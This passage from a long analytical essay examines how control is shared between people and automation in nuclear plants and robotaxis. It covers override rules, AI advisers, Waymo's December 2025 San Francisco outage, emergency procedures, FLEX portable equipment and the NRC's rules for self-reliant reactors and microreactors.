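| Override only in unusual events, with perfect recognition | 159 | 14 | 173 |
| Override only in unusual events, with imperfect recognition | 229 | 69 | 298 |

In the last row, the crew recognises 70 per cent of unusual events and mistakes 3 per cent of ordinary ones for unusual ones. This crew still does better than one that never overrides, but it would do worse if it mistook more than about 8 per cent of ordinary events for unusual ones. The best override rule therefore depends on premise 1, because someone has to tell the two kinds of event apart while they are happening.

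The calculation favours the crew because it assumes that people judge the automation equally well in both kinds of event. At Halden, none of the seven crews with a false valve indication ordered the backup valve closed in time. If a confused crew caught only 30 per cent of the automation's wrong actions in unusual events and stopped 20 per cent of its right ones, there would be 350 mistakes in those 1,000 demands, compared with 300 if the crew left the automation alone.

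Designers can avoid some of this difficulty by letting operators override the automation based on instrument readings instead of a diagnosis. Since the Three Mile Island accident, emergency procedures have let operators stop water injection only when certain conditions hold, including that the water in the reactor is well below its boiling point. A crew can check that without knowing what caused the emergency.

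### Procedures that pause and displays that show limits

Designers can automate some parts of a computerised procedure, such as judging whether a step is complete, and leave the operator to choose the next step and control the equipment. In *Adaptive Automation in Control Rooms*, Fernandes, Bisio and Bye (2024) argue that procedures with adaptive automation could significantly affect safety by influencing operators.

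NuScale planned to divide reactor startup into several automatic sequences. After each one, the automation would stop while operators verified that everything had gone correctly, and the next would begin only when they started it. A pause like this is useful if there is something specific to check. If a procedure required approval at each of its 60 steps, operators would probably start approving them out of habit.

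Operators also need to see what the automation is doing between pauses. NuScale planned one screen that listed every active sequence and its progress, with a red box around any that had failed. O'Hara and Higgins note that operators often miss changes in what automation is doing, especially in systems with many modes.

It is even more useful to show people that automation is nearing its limit before it fails. The 1985 China Airlines dive began after an engine lost power. The autopilot kept the wings level by turning the control wheel further and further, until the autopilot reached its limit. The captain then disconnected it, and the aircraft rolled over. The crew could have seen the wheel turning but were watching their instruments instead.

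A display could show such limits. In the earlier example of a slowly leaking tank, suppose the inlet valve is normally 40 per cent open but is now 70 per cent open and opening by another 2 percentage points a minute. In 15 minutes the valve will be fully open and the controller will be unable to increase the inflow any further. A display that showed this would give the crew those 15 minutes to find the leak.

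### AI advisers in control rooms

An AI adviser might diagnose a fault, predict how the plant will behave or suggest the next step, but few published tests come close to this in an emergency. Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *AutoGraph*, automated the narrower job of matching the wording of a procedure to the buttons on the control screens and clicking them. They tested their software on five tasks with 29 steps in all, using a simulator of the HTR-PM, a Chinese plant with two gas-cooled reactors, and report that it made the tasks significantly faster.

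The human participants were six graduate students, and the researchers offered a reward to the fastest to create time pressure and provoke mistakes. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the software compares with a licensed crew. The software also had a written procedure for every task, so the test can't show whether it would choose the right response without one.

Software that uses the same screens as operators may be affected by the same faults in them. Xiao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Interface-Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms*, analysed 59 reported events at Chinese nuclear plants from 2021 to 2025. Interface problems, such as confusing labels or layouts, contributed to 42.6 per cent of them. The odds that staff had departed from a procedure were 2.35 times as high in those events as in the others.

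The researchers say that this more than doubles the likelihood of a departure, but odds and likelihood are different. If staff departed from procedures in 40 per cent of events without interface problems, an odds ratio of 2.35 would mean they did so in 61 per cent of events with them. The estimate is also very uncertain because it is based on only 59 events. A standard approximation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval at least as wide as about 0.8 to 7, so the data are compatible with no effect. A misleading label could still plausibly cause errors both in people and in software that finds buttons by name.

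Nuclear regulators have accepted AI in principle but are cautious about giving it control. The American, British and Canadian regulators set out joint principles in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). The regulators consider how autonomous an AI system is and how serious its failure would be. By these criteria, a system that advises operators is easier to justify than one that operates safety equipment, because a trained person can reject its advice. The principles are not a licensing standard, so an applicant would still have to show that a particular system was safe.

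This approach relies heavily on the person who approves the advice. *Identifying Requirements for Effective Human-Automation Teamwork* (Joe, O'Hara and colleagues, 2014) points out that designers can give automation the authority to act, but people always keep the responsibility. If licensed operators accepted wrong advice as often as the students in the spacecraft experiment did, they would approve half of an adviser's errors. Tests of AI advisers should therefore measure how often crews reject plausible wrong advice, as well as how accurate the adviser is.

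### The San Francisco power cut

Shared control can also fail when too many machines need a person at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo robotaxis stopped in the streets with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that their choice is safe. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and the delays added to the congestion. In effect, the cars were using management by consent, and they waited when nobody answered.

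Independent reports support a backlog but show more disruption than one would expect from the figure of 7,000 crossings. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports that about 70 remote workers were available at any time for Waymo's whole fleet, and that 63 reports were made of cars stopped in intersections. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, reports almost 1,600 stops of two minutes or more. People had to move about 60 cars by hand, and one car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

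City officials struggled to reach Waymo. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), a report based on the mayor's text messages, records that at 5:46 p.m. he told Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo suspended its service at 6 p.m., but the chief executive did not text him to confirm this until after 8:24 p.m.

The power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). CBS News reports that the cars lost contact with their base, which would have kept them from getting an answer even if a worker had been free. The available accounts don't show how many cars stopped for each reason. Either way, the power cut made the cars need help and also made help harder to get. This is a common-cause failure, because all the cars relied on the same remote workers.

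A rough calculation shows how quickly such a system can fail. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) puts Waymo's fleet at more than 2,500 cars, or about 36 for each of its 70 remote workers. Suppose, using invented figures, that each car normally asks for help once every two hours and each answer takes a minute. The fleet then makes about 21 requests a minute, and on average 49 workers are free.

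Now suppose that 800 of the cars are in a city with no traffic lights, and each asks for help after every eight minutes of driving. If the workers keep up with requests from elsewhere, about 350 of the 800 cars will be stopped at any moment, for about six minutes each. If confused traffic makes each answer take two minutes instead of one, about 630 cars will be stopped, for half an hour each, almost five times as long.

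The calculation also assumes that the cars don't get in each other's way. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so workers might have had to free them in a particular order. Doing so is difficult if the company treats each car as a separate problem.

Experts disagreed about the remedy. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told the Cyprus Mail that the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection and blamed regulators for requiring one. More remote workers would have shortened the backlog, but they couldn't have helped a car that had lost its connection. Such a car needs a safe action it can take alone, and stopping in an intersection is a poor choice.

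Waymo chose to improve the automation, promising to make its software better at handling power cuts (Bloomberg, *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure*, 2025). That may solve the problem of dark traffic lights but not the problem of many cars needing help at once. In July 2026, after Waymo cars were involved in gridlock during San Francisco's Independence Day celebrations, the mayor asked for statewide standards for robotaxis in emergencies and at major events (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic*, 2026).

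Similarly, a crew that runs several reactors may be large enough for ordinary work but too small for an event that affects all of them. The NRC approved NuScale's proposal to run up to 12 reactors from a single control room with at least six licensed operators. If one reactor trips, the whole crew can attend to it, but an earthquake or the loss of the grid could trip all 12 at once. NuScale therefore designed each reactor to depend very little on its operators, with passive cooling that can last for more than 30 days.

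## Procedures, equipment and training for events beyond the design basis

People can prepare for the damage an unforeseen event would do, even though they can't write instructions for the event itself. An accident can harm the public only if the plant loses one of a few safety functions, though there are many ways to lose them.

### From naming the accident to restoring a function

Until the early 1980s, most US reactors had event-based emergency procedures. Operators identified the accident, such as a burst pipe, and then followed the procedure for it. This worked if the procedures covered the accident, it happened without other failures and it looked the way they described, but the crew at Three Mile Island had no procedure that fitted.

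The NRC then made plants rewrite their procedures so that operators could also respond to symptoms, whatever their cause. Reactors designed by Westinghouse now use both event-based and symptom-based procedures. After a shutdown, the crew follows a common procedure that leads to separate ones for a leak or a burst steam generator tube. Meanwhile, one person repeatedly checks six critical safety functions in a fixed order. Each check is a short decision tree that ends in a colour. Red means the crew must stop what it is doing and restore the function. Orange also requires prompt action, but only after all six checks have found no red. If the result is yellow, the crew decides whether to act, and green means the function is satisfactory.

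The table shows one check with invented readings. Exact limits differ between plants.

| Order | Function | Reading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the chain reaction stopped | Neutron power is far below 5 per cent and falling | Green |
| 2 | Cool the core | Water leaving the core is at 590 °F (310 °C), well below boiling at that pressure | Green |
| 3 | Remove heat through the steam generators | Water is low in every generator, and almost none is flowing in | Red |
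| 4 | Protect the reactor vessel from cooling too fast under pressure | Not yet checked | |
| 5 | Protect the containment | Not yet checked | |
| 6 | Keep the right amount of water in the reactor circuit | Not yet checked | |

The operator acts at the third line because nothing below it can take priority. The crew can follow the restoration procedure without knowing why the water stopped. They first check whether the reactor needs the steam generators, since a large pipe break can carry the heat away by itself. If the reactor does need them, the crew tries the auxiliary feedwater pumps, then the main pumps, then lower-pressure pumps. If the generators get too dry, the crew opens relief valves on the reactor circuit and pumps cold water through it, a method called feed and bleed.

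In June 1985 the Davis-Besse plant lost all feedwater after several pieces of equipment failed and an operator pressed the wrong buttons. The plant's symptom-based procedure called for feed and bleed. The shift supervisor held off because it would have spilled radioactive water into the containment and he expected to recover the pumps. Operators ran to the pump rooms and restarted the pumps by hand, and water reached the steam generators again after about 12 minutes. The procedure had identified the right function and a way to restore it without a diagnosis, but it couldn't ensure that the supervisor would take a drastic step while a milder one still looked possible.

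These procedures also assume that certain equipment still works. In a station blackout, Westinghouse crews keep checking the six functions but don't use the restoration procedures, because those assume that at least one main safety circuit has power. A wrong reading can also produce a wrong colour, just as the false valve indication misled the crews at Halden. A computer can work through the trees and display the colours, so the check alone is not a good reason to keep people. People are harder to replace when every listed source of water has failed and someone has to find another.

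### When the core begins to melt

If the crew cannot restore cooling, it moves from the emergency procedures to severe accident management guidelines. At a Westinghouse plant, this happens when the temperature above the core passes 1,200 °F (649 °C) and attempts to lower it have failed. The crew then aims to keep radioactive material inside the containment, even if that means giving up equipment or fuel it had been trying to save.

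The people in charge also change. Engineers and managers gather in a technical support centre, usually close to the control room. The engineers compare possible actions, a senior manager chooses one, and the operators carry it out. Until the centre is ready, the operators use their own short guideline.

Emergency procedures give commands because analysts have worked out in advance that each step should help. Severe accident guidelines mostly give advice, because once a core starts to melt, the same step can help or do harm. Water cools hot fuel, but the resulting steam reacts with the metal cladding and produces hydrogen. Venting the containment may stop it from bursting but also releases radioactive gas.

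Spraying water into the containment shows why a fixed command would be dangerous. Suppose the gas inside is 60 per cent steam, 32 per cent air and 8 per cent hydrogen. With that much steam, the hydrogen can't burn. A spray that condenses five-sixths of the steam lowers the pressure, but it also removes half of the gas, leaving a mixture of 20 per cent steam, 64 per cent air and 16 per cent hydrogen, which can explode. Whether to spray depends on how close the containment is to failing and how much hydrogen it holds, and the instruments may no longer give reliable readings of either.

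US plants adopted these guidelines voluntarily in the 1990s. After Fukushima, NRC inspectors found that every plant had them, but that many didn't regularly update them or practise using them. NRC staff wanted to make the guidelines compulsory, but the commissioners declined in 2015, and the industry promised to maintain them.

### What the American rule requires

In March 2012 the NRC ordered US plants to prepare for losing all their normal power and cooling. In August 2019 it issued a final rule that turned the orders into a general regulation, 10 CFR 50.155. The current wording is in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, under *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events*.

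| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Extreme natural events | Maintain or restore core cooling, spent fuel pool cooling and the containment across the whole site, assuming the loss of all alternating-current power and of normal access to the place where the plant sends its heat |
| Outside help | Obtain and use outside resources for as long as the site needs them |
| Explosions and fires | Maintain or restore the same capabilities after losing large areas of the plant, with guidelines on firefighting, limiting fuel damage and reducing releases |
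| Equipment for natural events | Provide enough capacity, and reasonable protection from hazards as large as those in the design basis |
| People | Train everyone who would carry out the work |
| Spent fuel pools | Measure the water level remotely |

The first row specifies a damaged condition but not whether a flood, an earthquake or a storm caused it. A plant can therefore prepare for natural events that nobody has described, as long as those events leave the plant in roughly that condition. The explosion and fire guidelines cover a different kind of damage, in which the plant may still have power but has lost part of the site.

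The equipment row is the weakest because the rule still requires protection only against the flood and earthquake hazards assumed in plants' original designs. After Fukushima, plants recalculated these hazards with newer methods, and some got larger values. A flood that exceeds the original values could disable both the installed equipment and its portable replacement, which is the common-cause failure the portable equipment is meant to prevent.

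Power Magazine's *NRC Greenlights Final Rule Governing Nuclear Plant Mitigation of Severe Events* reports that the commissioners approved the rule by three votes to two in January 2019. Jeff Baran, who voted against it, objected that plants could prepare for outdated hazards, but the majority preferred to deal with the recalculated hazards plant by plant. The NRC's *MBDBE final rule Regulatory Analysis* records that the commissioners also removed a requirement for drills and parts of the training requirement, although the supporting guidance still covers drills.

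The final text also omits a useful requirement from the NRC's 2015 proposal, which would have made plants integrate two sets of guidelines with their emergency operating procedures. A later NRC draft had kept the requirement. Plants can still link the documents, and they have good reason to, because a crew loses time if it has to work out which document applies.

The rule hadn't changed by 10 July 2026, when the online code still gave only the 2019 rule as its source. The licensing overhaul that the NRC proposed that month would amend many neighbouring regulations, but not this one. A further proposal in September covers earthquake design and the licensing of control-room staff, among other subjects, and *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) lists no change to the mitigation rule. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes rule changes in response to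 EO*, the nearest regulation that the NRC has proposed to retire concerns how new reactors would withstand an aircraft crash.

### FLEX in three phases

US plants meet most of the rule's requirements for natural events with a strategy called FLEX, short for "diverse and flexible coping strategies". It has three phases, and each must last until the next is ready.

| Phase | Equipment | Typical work |
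|---|---|---|
| 1 | Installed in the plant | Cool the reactor with steam-driven pumps, and switch off less important equipment to save the batteries |
| 2 | Portable, stored on site | Clear debris, haul pumps and generators into place, and connect hoses and cables |
| 3 | Delivered from outside | Add larger generators and pumps, and restore long-term cooling |

The industry keeps the equipment for the third phase at two centres, in Memphis and Phoenix, and plans to deliver it to any US plant within about a day. The fittings are standardised, so one plant can use another's equipment.

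The most important decision may come in the first hour, when the crew has to declare that power won't be back soon. A battery that stores 2,000 ampere-hours, for example, will last 5 hours if the plant draws 400 amperes. If operators cut the load to 150 amperes after one hour, the remaining 1,600 ampere-hours will last another 10 hours and 40 minutes, for a total of 11 hours and 40 minutes. If they wait a second hour, the total falls to 10 hours, and each further hour of delay shortens it by another 1 hour and 40 minutes.

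A crew has reason to hesitate before declaring an extended loss of power, because cutting the load turns off lights and instruments, and the grid might come back in ten minutes. Many procedures therefore set a deadline for the declaration, so that the crew doesn't have to predict when the grid will recover. A deadline is sensible if an early declaration does little harm.

### Does the preparation work?

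There is little direct evidence because no US plant is known to have needed the full FLEX strategy in an emergency. At Duane Arnold the portable equipment stayed where it was. In December 2016 an emergency diesel generator at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona broke apart during a test, and the NRC let the reactor run for weeks during repairs, partly because the owner had brought in portable generators. That shows that such equipment is useful as a spare, but it is little evidence of how well crews could move it through storm debris in the dark.

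A slower emergency in Ukraine offers some support. In June 2023 the destruction of the Kakhovka dam drained the reservoir that supplied cooling water to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. Workers drilled 11 wells and used groundwater instead to keep the plant's cooling ponds full. But all six reactors had been shut down for months, so they needed far less water than running reactors, and the workers had weeks to drill.

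Drills and inspections provide better evidence about parts of the strategy. Under industry guidance, plants check that crews can finish time-critical jobs in time, most strictly for jobs due in the first six hours. Inspectors can look for missing hoses, flat tyres or connections that don't fit. But a drill on a dry afternoon, with a rested crew that knows the route, probably underestimates how long the job would take in a real emergency. Twenty successful drills in a row would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate was below about 14 per cent in conditions like those in the drills.

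Analysts have to estimate how often people would fail. Most methods for doing so were developed for control rooms, where a crew presses buttons and reads displays. There were so few data on hauling and connecting portable equipment that in 2020 the NRC published estimates from a panel of experts. Such estimates are very sensitive to conditions that affect every step. If a strategy has five steps that must all succeed, and each fails independently 2 per cent of the time, the strategy fails in about 10 per cent of attempts. If darkness, fatigue and debris raise the failure rate of each step to 10 per cent, the strategy fails in about 41 per cent of attempts.

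The NRC's analysis of Duane Arnold implies a failure rate near the optimistic end of the range. It credits portable equipment with cutting risk roughly tenfold, so the analysts must have assumed that equipment and crew together would fail in no more than about 1 in 10 of the cases where they were needed. If they would instead fail in 3 out of 10, and the equipment is relevant to nearly every path to core damage, the estimated chance of core damage rises from 8 to about 24 in 10,000. The equipment would still remove 70 per cent of the risk. Portable equipment is therefore probably worth having even if the published estimates are much too optimistic, but this does not show that it makes the plant safe.

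Equipment failures add to the uncertainty. Test data from US plants suggest that portable pumps and generators fail more often than installed ones. A spare set helps if the first one won't start, but not if flooding blocks the road to both.

### Training for surprise

People can also practise responding to surprises. Annemarie Landman and colleagues (2018) trained 20 pilots on faults that made an unfamiliar simulated aircraft hard to control. Half met the faults in a predictable order, while the other half met more varied faults with less warning. The second group took longer to identify the faults in training, but understood and handled a new surprise scenario better. Each group had only ten pilots, and the test came soon after training, so the experiment can't show how long the benefit lasts. The results suggest that instructors shouldn't judge training by how smoothly the sessions go.

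A control-room exercise might give a crew a failed pump, a false valve indication and no procedure that fits both. The crew would have to start from the safety function it needed to maintain, decide which readings it could trust and look for equipment that still worked. Instructors would need to vary the solution, or crews would memorize it. Some scenarios should have no good solution, because a crew that expects every exercise to be solvable may keep trying to save the core when it should be protecting the containment.

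Unexpected events can require different skills. Lackman and Söderlund draw on the psychologist James Reason's study of rescues, which found that some emergencies leave no time for analysis, so people have to rely on fast intuition. A pilot in a stall needs that intuition, while a crew looking for a new source of cooling water has to find one by reasoning. Practising either skill probably does little to improve the other.

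Lackman and Söderlund also want simulator training to compensate wherever designers automate a function completely. They list modest equipment: torches, portable fire extinguishers, and automatic valves that people can also turn by hand. The torches and manual control matter because a crew that has worked out which valve to use still has to find it and move it.

### Permission to depart from the rules

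A crew may also need to take an action that the rules forbid. In the United States, 10 CFR 50.54(x) lets a plant depart from its licence conditions or technical specifications, the legally binding limits on how it runs. This applies in an emergency when the action is reasonable and immediately needed to protect the public, and no adequate action within the rules is immediately apparent. Because technical specifications generally require plants to follow their written emergency procedures, the permission can cover departures from those procedures too.

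Under the next paragraph, 50.54(y), at least one licensed senior operator at an operating reactor must approve the action beforehand. The plant does not have to wait for the NRC, but it must report a departure from its technical specifications within an hour. The NRC's July 2026 proposal would change other parts of 50.54 but not this permission.

Aviation has a broader version. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, a US pilot in command may break any flight rule to the extent needed to deal with it. In both industries, the decision belongs to someone who is close to the problem, knows the system and will have to explain the choice afterwards.

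Legal permission to act may not be enough. At Fukushima Daiichi, TEPCO's headquarters told the site superintendent, Masao Yoshida, to stop pumping seawater into Unit 1 while the government considered the matter. Yoshida quietly told his staff to ignore the order, then announced it for headquarters to hear. The plant was better off because he disobeyed, but no organisation can rely on a manager doing that, so it has to settle beforehand which decisions the site can make alone.

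Wide discretion is also risky because a crew that misunderstands the plant may depart from a correct procedure. The US provision limits this risk by allowing departures only when no adequate permitted action is apparent. That protects against impatience better than against a confident misdiagnosis, because a crew that has misunderstood the plant may sincerely see no permitted action that would work. Someone who hasn't taken part in the diagnosis may be a better safeguard than stricter wording.

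### Does a plan turn the event into a planned one?

An event hardly seems unplanned if a plant has equipment, guidelines and trained people for it. The original argument then implies that engineers should automate the response.

Automatic equipment could do some of this work. Connecting a particular generator to a particular socket is what the IAEA group called a "hard" manual task, since the steps are already written down. A plant could instead install another generator in a protected building and have it start automatically. If the expected damage is that specific and the cost is acceptable, this may well be better than sending people out with cables.

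Most preparation for events beyond the design basis leaves the exact response to be chosen during the event. Suppose a plant has four sources of water, three pumps, three places to connect them and two generators. Staff have 12 things to maintain and practise with, which can be combined in 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 72 ways. Planners can make sure the fittings match and the pumps are strong enough, but they can't know which tank will have cracked, which road will be blocked or which connection will be too radioactive to approach.

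A computer could search the 72 combinations faster than a crew if it had data on which equipment had survived. When the event has cut power to the sensors, someone may have to go and check the equipment. The crew may also need a combination that isn't among the 72, as the workers at Daiichi did when they wired car batteries together to open a relief valve.

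## Designs that rely on no human action

Workers at Fukushima Daiichi had to use car batteries to open a relief valve because the reactor was producing more heat than it could lose by itself. Some designers want to eliminate the need for such emergency work by building reactors that lose all their leftover heat through their own walls. These reactors would not need a person to open a valve or a computer to decide when to open it.

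A reactor's size strongly affects how fast it heats up without cooling. An hour after shutdown, the fuel still produces roughly 1 per cent of the reactor's full power, which is 30 megawatts in a 3,000-megawatt reactor. If that reactor's 100 tonnes of fuel stood dry and lost no heat, the fuel would warm by about 1 °C a second. A 10-megawatt reactor would produce only 0.1 megawatts at that point, and if its core contained 30 tonnes of graphite, the core would warm by about 7 °C an hour. If damage began after a rise of 400 °C, the core would take more than two days to get there. In practice it would take longer, because the fuel produces less heat as time passes and some heat always escapes. If enough escapes, the core never reaches a damaging temperature.

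### Three ways to do without an operator

An inherent characteristic is a property of the reactor's materials or layout, such as fuel that absorbs more neutrons as it heats up. A passive safety feature is something engineers add, such as a duct that lets air rise past the reactor vessel. Autonomous control is automation that runs without human supervision. All three can work without an operator, but they depend on different things.

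| | Inherent characteristic | Passive safety feature | Autonomous control |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | The right materials in the right arrangement | Clear flow paths and valves in the right position | Sensors, logic, power and working actuators |
| How it can fail | A disturbance is too large for it to absorb | Something blocks a weak natural flow | A reading or the specification is wrong |
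| How maintenance can cause the failure | Staff load the wrong fuel | Staff leave a valve shut or a duct covered | Staff give every channel the same wrong setting |

Inherent characteristics are the hardest to disable, but they have limits. Reactivity measures how strongly a core tends to raise its own power. Suppose pulling out a control rod adds 300 units of reactivity and each 1 °C of heating removes 5. The core then heats up by 60 °C and settles. If the rod added 1,500 units, the core would have to heat up by 300 °C, which might damage the fuel. Cooling also restores reactivity, so a chain reaction that stopped because the core heated up can restart as the core cools, unless something else suppresses it.

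Engineers have tested such behaviour on real reactors. On 3 April 1986, at the EBR-II reactor in Idaho, they disabled the automatic shutdown and switched off the cooling pumps with the reactor at full power. The core heated up, its power fell by itself, and the fuel was undamaged. Later that day they cut off the reactor's route for removing heat, with the same result. In 2023 engineers stopped the forced cooling of both reactors at the HTR-PM plant in China, and both cooled down naturally. These tests are good evidence of how the reactors respond to the disturbances the engineers chose, but the engineers had prepared the reactors and knew they were intact.

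Passive features depend on much weaker forces than pumps provide. In a loop 10 metres high, if the cold water is 50 kilograms per cubic metre denser than the hot, the difference in weight drives the flow with a pressure of about 0.05 bar. A main coolant pump in a large reactor adds about 6 bar. The loop can partly compensate for an obstruction, because slower water gets hotter and rises more strongly. If a half-closed valve quadruples the resistance, the flow falls by only about 37 per cent, but a fully closed valve stops it. The isolation condenser at Fukushima needed no pumps, but it stopped cooling the reactor when its valves closed.

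Maintenance errors matter more when nobody is there to notice them. Suppose someone leaves a cooling valve shut once every 100 years of operation, and the next inspection always finds the error. With monthly inspections, the valve is wrongly shut about 0.04 per cent of the time. With an inspection every two years, the figure is 1 per cent. But a plant that needs less maintenance gives staff fewer chances to make the mistake.

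A reactor with no crew may rely on either physics or autonomous control software for its safety, and the software has all the weaknesses of other automation.

### The five criteria for a self-reliant plant

Since April 2026, US regulations have included a class of reactor whose safety does not depend on its operators. The class belongs to Part 53, a set of licensing rules for reactors of any technology. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* sets out five criteria, and the NRC decides whether a design meets them when it approves the plant's operating licence. The examples in the right-hand column do not come from the regulation.

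| | What the applicant must show | A plant that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The plant meets the safety performance criteria without relying on people to mitigate an event | One that stays within its limits only if operators start a pump |
| 2 | The risk assessment gives acceptable results without relying on human action | One whose risk is acceptable only because crews usually restore power |
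| 3 | The function allocation leaves no safety function dependent on a credited human action | One where an operator has to isolate a burst steam generator tube |
| 4 | Credible human errors can't disable the safety features, and equipment failures don't create a need for manual operation | One with a passive cooler that operators can switch off |
| 5 | Defence in depth needs no important human action | One whose last layer is a pump that a crew hauls into place |

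The first three criteria overlap because they test for the same dependence on people in the safety limits, the risk figures and the function allocation. This makes it harder for an applicant to hide a human task by leaving it out of one analysis. The fourth criterion covers harmful actions as well as actions people might need to take. At Three Mile Island, for example, the crew cut back a safety system that was working. The fourth criterion requires a designer to prevent such an error or show that it isn't credible.

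The criteria do not require inherent safety. An applicant can meet the fourth criterion with inherent characteristics or with "engineered protections against human failures", so an automatic system that people can't interfere with might also qualify. Such a system would be harder to justify than an inherently safe design, because the applicant would have to show that no credible equipment failure would require a person to act. Locking people out would also stop them from correcting the automation's errors.

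Self-reliant plants have separate rules for their operators. At a conventional plant, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) evaluates and licenses each operator individually. Operators at a self-reliant plant work under a general licence, which covers everyone who holds the job and completes the owner's programme. They don't apply to the NRC, and the NRC doesn't administer their initial examinations, although it approves the examination programme and can suspend people. The NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) proposes a similar scheme in a further set of rules called Part 57. Under that proposal, owners would report the operators' names once a year and would not need a simulator of the full control room.

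Part 57 would also remove fixed crew sizes. A conventional US plant with one operating reactor normally needs at least two senior operators and two other operators on each shift. Under Part 57, the owner would instead propose a staffing plan, support it with human factors analysis and get the NRC's approval. The plant would still need at least one licensed operator if anyone is to use the controls, because US law requires a licence for every person who manipulates them.

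### Events that nobody analysed

An applicant can meet all five criteria without showing anything about an event that the analysts left out. The fourth criterion applies explicitly to analysed events, and the others depend on the results of the same analyses. These analyses can cover many events, including very rare ones, but not events that nobody thought of.

Inherent characteristics still offer some protection in such events because they respond to the reactor's condition, whatever caused it. Fuel that absorbs more neutrons when hot does so after an earthquake, a software fault or sabotage, without any signal having to match a stored pattern. But an event can also change how the reactor behaves. In some gas-cooled reactors, for example, water that leaks into the core slows the neutrons and can raise the reactivity, so an analysis that assumed a dry core would no longer apply.

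The NRC's Part 57 would let generally licensed operators depart from licence conditions in an emergency, as senior operators at large plants already can. The agency does not expect these operators to have any role in performing safety functions. It would give them the authority because it acknowledges that some emergencies are "unanticipated and, therefore, unforeseeable". The rule would therefore keep people in reserve for events that nobody planned for, which the design was meant to make unnecessary.

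These people would struggle to help if the event developed quickly. The NRC expects that operators at some plants may go for very long periods without needing to move the reactivity controls by hand, which is an extreme form of the problem Bainbridge described. An operator in another city also can't check for steam on the side of a building, as someone did at Fukushima. The proposed rule would require displays for judging the plant's condition and a way to shut the reactor down immediately, but shutting it down wouldn't clear a blocked air duct.

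A reactor that heats up slowly partly makes up for this. If a mudslide buried the duct that cools the 10-megawatt reactor described above, the core would take more than two days to overheat. In that time, someone could notice the rising temperature, work out the cause, travel to the site and dig. In the earlier handover model, the design makes the available time *A* so long that even a slow and unprepared person may act in time. Designers who try to make premise 4 unnecessary may therefore also do the most to make it true.

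In ordinary operation, people still have to maintain the plant, supervise changes to the core while the reactor is shut down and carry out the emergency plan. At an unstaffed site that uses more highly enriched fuel, the owner would have to check the fuel inventory at least every six months.

### The proposed rule for microreactors

The NRC published its Part 57 proposal on 1 May 2026. It covers microreactors, which range from a few kilowatts to tens of megawatts, and other reactors that pose similar risks. A design would have to meet two entry criteria.

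One is a limit on the radiation dose from an accident. The applicant must show that a person in the most exposed place outside the site would receive no more than 1 rem (10 millisieverts), about three times what an average American receives from natural sources in a year. The calculation assumes that the weather disperses the release poorly, that there is a single failure in the safety equipment, and that the person exposed takes no protective action. The comparable limit for large US reactors is 25 rem.

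The other criterion limits the reactor to 10 tonnes of uranium, plutonium and thorium in total. A dose limit alone wouldn't exclude a large reactor on a very large site, because radioactive material spreads out before it reaches the site boundary. The NRC would use the fuel limit instead of requiring further analysis of severe accidents. At large plants, traditional requirements such as the rule on portable pumps and generators have protected against accidents worse than those analysed.

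The NRC chose 10 tonnes after comparing a range of designs. Large, ordinary water-cooled reactors held between 71 and 154 tonnes at the start of an operating cycle. All the others held 9.3 tonnes or less, except a large molten salt reactor with about 43. The limit separates the designs the NRC studied, but it measures the danger only indirectly. If two reactors each held 9 tonnes of fuel, but one ran at 20 megawatts and the other at 200, the second would have ten times as much leftover heat to lose.

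Designs must also have six attributes: reactivity control, heat removal, retention of radioactive material, shielding, control of routine releases, and built-in security. The first two are the most relevant here. The reactor's power must fall automatically as the temperature rises, and highly reliable passive systems must be able to cool the reactor if the main cooling fails.

The proposal distinguishes three arrangements for running a plant with few or no people on site. In remote monitoring, people elsewhere watch the plant's data but can't control the reactor, while in remote operation they can also control it. In autonomous operation, the plant performs its functions without relying on "human intervention, external command, or active control system input". Read literally, this definition excludes a computer that continually adjusts the reactor, although most engineers would call that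 autonomous control. The NRC also expects some designs to include active equipment, so it is unclear which designs count as autonomous.

Part 57 would also sort plants by how much they depend on operators. An "operator-independent facility" is one that stays within the dose limit without any operator action. This test is weaker than Part 53's because it has no equivalent of the fourth criterion, so a plant could pass even if an operator's mistake could cause a large release.

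The proposal considers such mistakes elsewhere. It would let owners design their own fitness-for-duty programmes, which cover matters such as drug and alcohol testing, if the plant needs no operator action to stay within the dose limit or if no credible operator or maintenance error could cause a dose above it. Because the conditions are joined by "or", a plant that needs no operator action would qualify even if a drunk technician could cause an accident. Requiring both conditions would close the gap.

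The NRC put several relevant questions to the public:

- Should it replace the fuel limit with a measure of performance, such as how fast the core would heat up if no heat escaped?
- How should an applicant determine whether a credible operator or maintenance error could exceed the dose limit?
- Should it allow remote and autonomous operation of plants whose accidents would have small consequences, and what further requirements would that need?
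- How much weight should reviewers give to the single-failure criterion in designs with large safety margins?

The second question is the most revealing because the NRC was still looking for a way to decide which mistakes by maintenance staff are credible. Without one, a designer can't show that a plant is safe from those mistakes.

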